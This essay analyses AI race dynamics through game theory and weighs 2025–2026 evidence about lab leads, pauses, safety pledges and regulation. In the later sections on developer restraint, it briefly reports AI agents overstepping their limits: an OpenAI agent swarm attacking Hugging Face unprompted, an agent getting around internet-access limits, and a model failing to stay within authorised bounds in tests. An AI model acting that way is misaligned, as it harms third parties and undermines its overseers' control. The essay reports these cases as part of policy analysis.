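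In 2026 Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, argued that the fear that restrains nuclear powers can't restrain an AI race. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but if the campaigners are right, building a superintelligence is the same as firing it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence couldn't work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

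*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, disputes this with a simple game between two sides.

- If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0.
- If one side builds it, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that costs each side D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W.
- If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first AI matters.

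A side that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD. When p is greater than W/(W + D), this is less than the 0 it would get from joint restraint. If W is 10 and D is 90, for example, the threshold is 10%. The table shows what one side can expect when p is below or above the threshold.

| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| You build alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
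| Only the other side builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5%, you do better by building no matter what the other side does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, you do better by holding back if the other side holds back and building if it builds. The game is then a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase smaller game.

If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%. It reaches Ash's 50% only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. Ash worries about how bad it would be to lose, but that doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody loses when neither side builds.

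States in Tan's "suicide region" race at an expected loss, but any two of them that can still choose to stop are also in a stag hunt.

### How much trust a stag hunt needs

A promise to hold back in a stag hunt needs no later round to enforce it. A side that expects the other to keep the promise would only hurt itself by breaking it, even if nobody could punish the breach. This is a strong answer to the end-game view, which depends on the last round being a prisoner's dilemma.

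However, both sides building is also an equilibrium, so each side needs some confidence that the other will hold back. At p = 20%, building leaves you 10 worse off than holding back if the other side holds back, and 8 better off if it builds. Holding back is therefore better if you think the chance that the other side will hold back is above 8/18, or 44%. In general, that chance has to be above (1 − p)W/(pD).

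| Chance of catastrophe (p) | How sure you must be that the other side will hold back |
|---|---|
| 11% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

Just above the threshold, cooperating in a stag hunt is hardly easier than in a prisoner's dilemma. Ash's worry about losing also matters again. If the loss were 50 instead of 10, the threshold would still be 10%, but at p = 20% you would need to be 71% sure that the other side would cooperate, instead of 44%.

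Nuclear rivals face a similar problem, according to the LessWrong post. Each prefers peace, but a side that expects an attack would rather strike first and destroy some of the missiles aimed at it. Nuclear rivals have avoided such a strike so far, which is encouraging. But each could retaliate after an attack, while the loser of an AI race might not be able to.

The "trust dilemma" that Katzke and Futerman describe is another name for a stag hunt. They give three reasons why anybody who wants to race because they believe superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage should also believe that racing is extremely dangerous. They don't claim that superintelligence would in fact give this advantage.

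1. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence, since it could disable their nuclear forces. They might attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals didn't grasp what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if the race was so close that they expected to win.
2. An AI that could defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its owner if the owner lost control of it. A decisive lead also probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, which would leave little time to work out how to control the result.
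3. The few people in charge of the AI could overpower everybody else in their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states could avoid a race even if their scheme for checking on each other were far from perfect.

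Another of their examples points the other way. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. The United States will then build, because the 10% risk is smaller than the 20% risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too.

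The two examples differ mainly in how dangerous it is to build alone. In the payoffs, a state that races alone does almost as badly as one that loses, while in the American example it has a 90% chance of being fine. The argument therefore holds only if the three dangers add up to much more than 10%. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is and don't put numbers on the other two.

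### Leaders who would build anyway

A leader who puts p below the threshold is still in a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong post notes that Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. But if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, an estimate of 10% only just reaches the threshold. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance is "not zero", which could be above or below almost any threshold. All three men run companies, and the American and Chinese governments have not published estimates, although Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI.

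The ratio of D to W is just as uncertain. The philosophy teacher thinks nine to one is a conservative guess, since catastrophe probably means extinction. A reader replied that the gain from winning could exceed the loss from catastrophe, because the winner might shape the whole future according to his own values. If the gain were three times the loss, the threshold would be 75%.

The same reader pointed out that an individual leader might hope for superintelligence to save him from dying of old age. Such a leader wouldn't value a world without superintelligence at 0. If he thought it as bad as losing the race, which is valued at -10 in the example, the threshold would double to 20%. The teacher answered that most people in government aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies may well be.

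Two leaders who both fear catastrophe may still race if each doubts that the other fears it. Suppose both put p at 20%, but one suspects that the other puts it at 5% and will build whatever happens. If he thinks this is more than 56% likely, he should build too. In the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, a small doubt about the other player helped cooperation, because he might be nicer than a selfish player. In a stag hunt, doubt works against cooperation, because the other side might not be frightened enough to hold back. Abraham and colleagues note that their model leaves out differing perceptions of risk, and they think cooperation requires common knowledge of the global risks.

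A side may also fear the other's AI more than its own, as in Tan's example. Whether building alone is attractive depends on the builder's estimate of p for its own project. A government that thinks a rival's AI would be reckless and its own fairly safe can therefore believe AI could cause a catastrophe and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

The value of p is also unlikely to stay the same. If safety research gradually lowered it from 20% to below 10%, the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement to hold back would last only until the technology was moderately safe. If both sides foresaw this, each would want to be ahead when it happened and would have a reason to stockpile chips and talent in the meantime. Still, a race that starts at 10% is better than one that starts at 20%.

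The post makes its case harder than it needs to be by assuming that only the first AI can cause a catastrophe. If each project instead carried an independent 20% risk, the total risk with both sides building would be 36%, and each side's expected payoff would be −32.4. A side that held back while the other built would have an expected payoff of −26. Each side should therefore hold back whatever the other does, and neither needs to trust the other.

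### A race whose end nobody can date

*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), criticises earlier race models, including the one by Armstrong and colleagues, for having fixed and known endpoints. A real race lasts for an unknown time, which depends partly on what the competitors do. A one-round model also cannot show whether the threat of a future race would make competitors keep a bargain now. The paper's own model has many rounds.

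1. Two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, and one is ahead. In each round, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may or may not produce a discovery.
2. A discovery earns income in every later round. The leader keeps all the income from what it alone knows, and the states split the income from what they both know.
3. Research sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states.
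4. One discovery will turn out to be "transformative AI", but nobody knows which. The state that makes it gains in every later round and the other loses in every later round. Neither can do anything more.
5. At the end of each round, the leader can give the other state some of its knowledge.

This race still has one winner and a last round, but neither has a set date. In one of the paper's main examples, research produces a discovery in 40% of rounds, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one. If only the leader does research, the race has a 4% chance of ending in any given round and lasts 25 rounds on average. The states can't reason back from the last round because there is always a chance of another.

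Stafford and Trager look for a bargain that both states would keep voluntarily. The laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one. If either cheats, both go back to racing. The leader gets a safe path to victory, and the laggard gets a steady income without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents.

In the example, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. A laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader that is three or more ahead does not fear a race enough to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". It arises when ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up anyway, and if they are worth a great deal, no gap prevents a race.

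Higher stakes can help sustain a bargain. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's loss in each round from 4 to 1, the bargain failed at every gap, because the leader no longer minded a race enough to give something up to avoid it. In an unusually large dispute, the gain from cheating grows while the punishment stays the same. In Stafford and Trager's model, the punishment is the race itself, so it grows with the prize. A dispute much larger than those around it, as in Klein's parts maker example, is therefore more dangerous than a relationship in which everything is at stake from the beginning.

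Paying the laggard to stay out of the race is sometimes less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. While the leader pays, the gap widens until the laggard is too far behind to race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would start racing shortly before that point. The leader foresees that and would stop paying even earlier, so the deal unravels by backward induction. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to retaliate, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager also found parameter values for which paying works and sharing knowledge doesn't.

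The bargain survived in some tests where the leader couldn't see whether the laggard was doing secret research, and in some where the laggard couldn't see what the leader had discovered. Secret research may not be worthwhile if transformative AI is a long way off, because the secret researcher has to pay its own costs and risks being exposed by an accident.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and got help with civilian nuclear power. Some historians doubt that the United States meant it as such a bargain. The nuclear powers had also already won the race to build the weapons, so the other states were not promising to stand aside while someone else finished.

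The laggard in the model does promise exactly that. The leader keeps the transformative discovery for itself, and the laggard then bears the loser's cost forever. The laggard accepts because it expects to lose anyway and would rather have some income first. That might suit a small country far behind, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States agreeing to it while either thought it could win.

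The model also assumes a constant 10% chance that the next discovery is the transformative one. If both states could see the finish approaching, the chance would rise over time, and they might begin to defect well in advance. Stafford and Trager claim only that the steps to transformative AI are unknown for the near term.

Abraham and colleagues also built a version of their game with many rounds and an unknown end. Suppose being first to AGI is worth 80 more than being second, and a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 60%, for an expected gain of 8. If the added risk lowers its payoff by 3, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the countries also earn money from ordinary AI while they wait. Each earns 3 a round if both are careful and 2 if both speed up, while a country that speeds up alone earns 5. If either country speeds up, both do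 so from then on. By their formula, cooperation can then last as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 36%.

Cooperation holds here because two careful countries earn more in the meantime than two hasty ones. If two hasty countries earned more, as they might while customers were eager for new products, the threat of a permanent race would not deter either country from rushing.

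### When being ahead isn't enough

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score wins even if its lead is tiny. In another preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager consider this too extreme, because the leader may be unlucky or bet on the wrong method. They add a number m, called decisiveness, to measure how reliably a lead turns into a win. The table shows the leading team's chance of winning a two-team race, calculated from their formula. A lead is the difference between the teams' scores, and a score is capability minus safety, as before.

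| Decisiveness (m) | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99% |
| Infinite (Armstrong and colleagues) | 100% | 100% |

In most of the cases they examined, a less decisive race was safer because cutting corners did less to improve a competitor's chance of winning. The earlier example of a repeated game with a final prize shows how much this could matter. With a 20% chance of a winner in each round, a cheat lost about 4.3 overall unless cheating improved his chance of winning the prize. Suppose cheating puts him 0.1 ahead of a rival he was level with. In a more decisive race (m = 6), his chance of winning rises by about 15 percentage points, so cheating is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than about 30. In a less decisive one (m = 1), it rises by only 2.5 points, and the prize must be worth more than about 170.

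Decisiveness also changes how information affects risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams were bitter enemies and their capabilities varied a good deal, they took more risks if they knew each other's capabilities than if each knew only its own. Emery and colleagues found that this holds only in highly decisive races, which in one of their examples meant a decisiveness parameter m above about 6.

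When everyone's capabilities are published, teams that discover they are close together cut corners to get ahead, while teams that discover they are far apart relax. If a small lead is nearly certain to win, the added risk in close races outweighs the added safety in lopsided ones. If leads are less reliable, the relaxed teams matter more. Teams that know only their own capability never learn that a rival has no real chance of winning, so they keep taking risks. Emery and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that teams are safest, or at least no less safe, when they don't know even their own capability.

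Which case fits AI depends on how people build it. If running known algorithms on more computers is enough, the team with the most computers can be fairly sure of winning, and m is high. If somebody still has to find the right algorithm, m is lower, and openness between rivals is more likely to make them careful.

Emery and colleagues still have only one contest with one prize, so nobody in their model has a later round in which to punish a cheat. In the LessWrong game, a second AI that could cause its own catastrophe gave the sides a reason to stay out. In their model, where the teams are already committed to racing, it makes disaster more likely, because each team relies partly on the other's precautions. When two complete enemies don't know how capable either of them is and the higher score always wins, the chance of disaster is 50% if only the winner's precautions count and 75% if both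 teams' precautions count equally.

### Leads that don't last

A developer that gets far ahead still might not be able to dominate anybody. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz doubts that the United States could turn AI into a decisive advantage over China soon enough to justify the effort. He notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have violently turned away the outsiders who tried to make contact.

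North Sentinel is weak evidence, as Mateusz partly admits, because outsiders have little to gain there. His definition of success also requires the winner to impose its values without doing morally unacceptable harm, and a ruthless winner might not care about that. The wars are better evidence, but the United States was trying to install friendly governments in those countries. A state that wanted only to shut down its rivals' data centres would have an easier job.

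Katzke and Futerman make a stronger case, although they assume a decisive advantage for the rest of their argument. They think a lead would be decisive only if AI produced a very sudden jump in military power and the leader could also prevent nuclear retaliation. If progress is gradual, other states have time to copy the technology, steal it or attack the project. They cite research suggesting that states can remain competitive without being at the frontier of a general technology such as electricity, because how widely they use it matters more. The leader may also struggle to keep its secrets, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.

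Nuclear retaliation could rule out a final round, because a loser whose missiles survive the winner's best attack can still do the winner terrible damage, whatever the state of the loser's AI. To prevent this, the winner would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, and be confident enough of success to risk its own cities. A superintelligence might manage that, but it is much harder than reaching superintelligence first.

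Kokotajlo's point that a one-year lead could be worth ten years of ordinary progress is the best reply to the argument from diffusion. If AI speeds up research enough, the leader may be too far ahead for rivals to catch up by copying, even though everybody's progress is gradual. Whether this happens depends on how much faster research gets and how quickly secrets spread, and the two sides disagree about both.

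A race without a decisive winner could also go badly. Mateusz thinks it might leave two heavily armed powers in a new cold war, with proxy conflicts and the danger that one of them puts AI in charge of nuclear weapons. But both powers could still reward and punish each other, as neighbours do. This would help them during the race only if they expected to keep dealing with each other afterwards.

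## Signs for and against a final round in AI since 2025

Events since 2025 offer some evidence of whether rivals will still be able to punish each other after an AI race. If leads in AI are becoming permanent, one developer may soon dominate the rest. If developers expect that, their promises and pauses should reflect it. Few outsiders can see unreleased models or training schedules, so much of the evidence comes from the companies, which have commercial reasons to describe both favorably.

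### How long a lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of each AI model into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

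Frequent changes of lead suggest that nobody is about to win for good, but Epoch's figure of a new leading model every seven weeks includes the many times companies overtook their own models. The first five record-holders on Epoch AI's list after reasoning models appeared in September 2024 were OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. Only two of those four changes of lead were between companies. OpenAI had held the record for more than six months when Google took it at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later. By Epoch's scores, Google led again when it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, and lost the lead to GPT-5.2 after 23 days.

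Counted by company, OpenAI has had something closer to a lasting lead, though a very thin one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released about seven weeks later, scored 161.0. Epoch gives each score an uncertainty range more than ten points wide, which is too wide to tell which model was better. In one edition of the index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1, slightly below a rival from OpenAI. In another it scored 156.6, which would have put Google first for two weeks.

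The economist DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, writes that if the top model's lead over the others has shrunk from 26% to 6%, this is no longer a "winner-take-all" market. The percentages don't mean much, because the scale of the index is arbitrary. Epoch AI explains that it chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150. A model that scored 160 would be 7% ahead of GPT-5, but if Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the same model would be 20% ahead. DeLong is right that the gap has shrunk, but he is writing about who will make money. AI companies could compete away each other's profits for years before one of them built something that let it dominate the others.

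Developers further back are not far behind either. Epoch AI at first estimated that the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of three months. It later put the average since January 2026 at four months, or eight points. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

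Open-weight models have fallen further behind the best models, as one would expect if leads were becoming permanent, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change since October 2025 as slight. Even with the longer lag, a developer that wanted to dominate everybody would have only a few months to do it before many others had models as good as the one it started with. It also couldn't recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

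### What a short lead could become

As Kokotajlo pointed out, even a short lead could become decisive once AI speeds up research. The highest score on Epoch's index has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer that is three months ahead leads by about 3.5 points. If all developers' research ran ten times faster, a three-month lead would be about 35 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three years apart.

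A straight line suggests that nothing of the kind has started, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks it has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement).

He and Epoch could both be right. Nobody knows how much more a model can do for each extra point, so steady progress on the index might hide faster progress in the abilities that matter. The index also depends on models that outsiders can test. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of "a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic was months ahead while the public rankings showed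 rivals nearly level. A company that kept its best models to itself could build up a decisive lead that the rankings would not show.

Late in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that give some indication of their private progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a chart of the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Both companies' figures are self-reported.

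More basically, the charts wouldn't show a developer pulling ahead in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, because loss doesn't depend on that stage. In this stage, models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

Publishing the charts is slight evidence against the final-round account, since a company that expected one winner soon would presumably rather hide its progress from rivals. However, a chart of past results reveals much less than a training method would. Publishing them might also make the race more dangerous, because bitter rivals in the model by Armstrong and colleagues sometimes took more risks when they knew each other's capabilities.

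### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has reported that its Claude models write more than 80% of the code it adds to its own systems, a figure that Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) repeats. But writing code is only part of the company's research. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI did all the coding instantly, the other 60% would still take as long as before, so research would go only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to remove 90% of the time it takes, including the waiting.

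An outside measure points in the same direction as Anthropic's, though it covers only one project. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code representing a very high level of effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Epoch treats the increase as a sign that AI is helping the contributors, which seems likely, but writing more software doesn't necessarily lead to discovering better ways to train models.

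Freedom Bunker also quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Amodei says AI can't yet build its successor without human involvement but may be able to soon. Both men work for companies that sell AI, and investors may well like to hear that a company's products are about to improve themselves. But Amodei was using the claim to argue for restrictions on his own company.

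Testing whether leads are becoming permanent would require comparing the developers' best models, released or not, over several generations in which AI did most of the research. If the same company stayed in front and its lead in capability widened each time, the first premise of the final-round argument would be correct, even if its rivals were never more than three months behind. If the others kept closing the gap, the premise would be wrong. However, a widening lead might become clear only shortly before the leader was powerful enough to ignore the evidence.

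### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the conditions in its new policy refer to competitors. It also pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

A developer that expected a final round would find it too risky to stop while others continued. It would lose nothing by promising to stop if everyone else did, as long as it thought they wouldn't. But a developer in a stag hunt would make the same promise and mean it, and we could tell the two apart only if the others did stop.

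Large stakes, rather than a final round, may also explain Anthropic's change of policy. The company made its original pledge when much less money was at stake. As with Klein's parts maker, the promise may have become too expensive to keep, even if Anthropic expected to be in business for decades. The view that large stakes weaken informal order fits the change at least as well as the end-game view does.

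### Twelve September

In an essay published on September 12, Amodei wrote that he wanted companies to slow the rate at which their models improve so that safety work could keep up, and he proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first step alone by giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second would require companies in democratic countries to cooperate, and the third would require an attempt to cooperate with authoritarian governments.

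The four biggest AI developers responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

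Even a developer that intended to race would want to persuade the others to hold back, so it would express the same agreement as one that intended to cooperate. The September statements are therefore weak evidence of what anyone planned to do.

Other motives could also explain the executives' cautious statements. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei gave this incident as one of his two reasons for writing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about the technology. Executives who had to answer for these events in public had good reason to sound cautious. The same report lists competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a slowdown, and notes that any of the leading companies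 could in theory slow down by itself at any time. None of them wanted to slow down much alone.

That reluctance fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The companies' failure to agree on a common pace would not prove that they were defecting either, since Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. If he is right, antitrust law could stop companies from agreeing to be careful.

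### What the developers gave up

A more informative sign is how much a company gives up when it shows restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. His main new example was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection against theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

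A six-week delay would reduce a developer's chance of winning more if the race were about to end. Suppose two developers are equally likely to finish first, and the gap between their finishing dates has a standard deviation of four months. The delay would cut one developer's chance of winning from 50% to about 37%. If the standard deviation were a year, because the end was further away or harder to predict, that chance would fall only to about 45%.

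A developer that thought only about winning would never accept the first of these losses, but one that also feared disaster might. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the rival's AI is as risky as the developer's own would have been without the delay, the six-week delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk of disaster from the developer's own AI by three or four percentage points. So Anthropic's delay doesn't show that its leaders reject the idea of a final round. It is better evidence against the claim that competitors in a final round will ignore the risk of disaster.

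The delay may also have slowed development less than it appears. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were also moving. It also began training its sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

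Moving researchers away from capabilities is hard to explain as a way of winning. But Anthropic would want better security even if it were racing for a decisive advantage and cared nothing for anybody else's safety, since a rival that stole its model would wipe out its lead at once.

Tech Trenches is more suspicious. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it begins, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had also already told investors, in its 26 October filing for a stock market listing, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. It kept selling new products throughout, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds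 had to buy them that day, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to the delay.

If investors don't punish a delay, the delay is a poor test of how much the company would sacrifice. The blogger concedes that the filing answers one of the blog's objections. A company that lies in a prospectus risks legal trouble, so Anthropic probably did put something off. That risk also makes the filing the most believable evidence of voluntary restraint.

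OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, and stopped more work in September, when an agent got around limits on its internet access. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in tests. A company that expected the race to end soon, and cared only about winning it, would have fixed the flaws and carried on. But agents that break into other people's computers also expose a company to lawsuits and investigations, and an AI that ignores its limits is a danger to its owner, so self-interest would be enough to explain the pauses without any cooperation between rivals.

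Liability gives a company a strong reason to hold back a release that might hurt customers or strangers, but much less reason to postpone pretraining, since a model that doesn't exist yet can't hurt anyone. It therefore explains Anthropic's delay in pretraining less well than OpenAI's decision not to release a model. ABC News reports that OpenAI also put off selling its shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. That could have been costly, though companies postpone such sales for many reasons.

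### Whether the others followed

Tan's argument that rivals will race at an expected loss assumes that one side's restraint has no effect on the other's. The events of 2026 are a rough test of that assumption. As early as August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the leading companies to racing drivers under a yellow flag, who have to slow down and may not overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because the companies had made no formal agreement. Only a company's own caution and what the others might do in response kept it from pulling ahead.

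Google may have overtaken its rivals. Freedom Bunker, which is not a strong source, reports that the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that by Google's account the last of them ranked first on an index of coding ability. If so, Google was releasing models quickly while Anthropic was holding some back, as the final-round account predicts. But models are usually trained months before release, so we can't tell from these releases whether Google had slowed work on its next model. Google also had less reason to stop, because it had not had a recent security incident.

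On 30 November, leaders of several AI developers called for limits or regulation within hours of each other. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes a memo by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman that proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers required to prove their safeguards before crossing each one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was no way forward without regulation.

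Pachocki's version of shared limits doesn't need a treaty. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan welcomed the data and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Discussing which measure to use is far from an agreement, but it is more than one would expect from rivals who each believed the other's restraint was worthless.

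The developers' one joint commitment requires little of them. On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they would police themselves. By early December, according to Ya Libnan, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Companies that planned to defect at the end would happily sign such an accord, but so would companies that wanted something stronger and couldn't get it from a president who opposed limits on the industry. The accord's terms are probably better evidence of the government's position than of the developers' intentions.

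Several developers have asked for binding rules, which suggests they doubt that reputation is enough to hold them all back. Amodei wrote that the only way to get everybody to comply was to put the rules into law. Because these developers know their competitors well, their requests give modest support to Hobbes's view that agreements need an enforcer. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, offered a less flattering explanation. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't.

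Sacks's charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Audits and risk assessments do cost a small company proportionately more. But Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and this would most slow the company with the best model for doing research. Anthropic would be among the companies hurt most, unless the rule mattered more to a rival that was catching up.

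### The problem with China

Amodei's plan makes an exception that looks very much like final-round reasoning. He still thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he called for a slowdown but also supported keeping advanced chips from China and protecting American models better against theft. He would slow down only within the existing US lead, which he estimates is rarely more than six to 12 months.

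Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks this is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require the United States to reach an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

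Amodei and Lifland disagree more about how China would respond to a pause than about whether there could be a winner. In a stag hunt, the more a side would lose by being beaten, the more trust it needs before it holds back. Amodei seems to regard a Chinese victory as a very large loss and doesn't trust China enough to risk it. Lifland hopes that a pause would earn some of the missing trust. Nobody has tried a pause, so there is no evidence of who is right. Pausing first would also be a gamble, because a seven-month lead leaves little time to wait for a response.

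Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects to the rest of Amodei's strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example of good practice and competition for talent and customers makes other companies copy it. But the strategy works best for the leading company, so Anthropic has a reason to stay in front. Mowshowitz argues that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better behaviour, and that the trade-off is bad if the best current practice is still inadequate.

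### Who can still punish a developer

The race to the top is a fairly pure example of informal order. Amodei tells people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. People spread the word about anybody who falls short and refuse to deal with them, much as the Shasta County ranchers gossiped about a careless neighbour. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care.

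Employees also have some power over their own companies. Ya Libnan mentions an Axios report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of the report. A company has to listen to employees it can't replace, and their influence may well explain some of the restraint in 2026.

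But researchers' influence depends on the company needing them. If AI came to do nearly all the research, a developer would care much less whether researchers wanted to work there. Their threat to leave would then weaken just when the temptation to cut corners was strongest. The diamond trade has the same problem with an old dealer who has no children. Customers, investors and courts would probably keep their power for longer, though none of them could do much to anyone who held a decisive strategic advantage.

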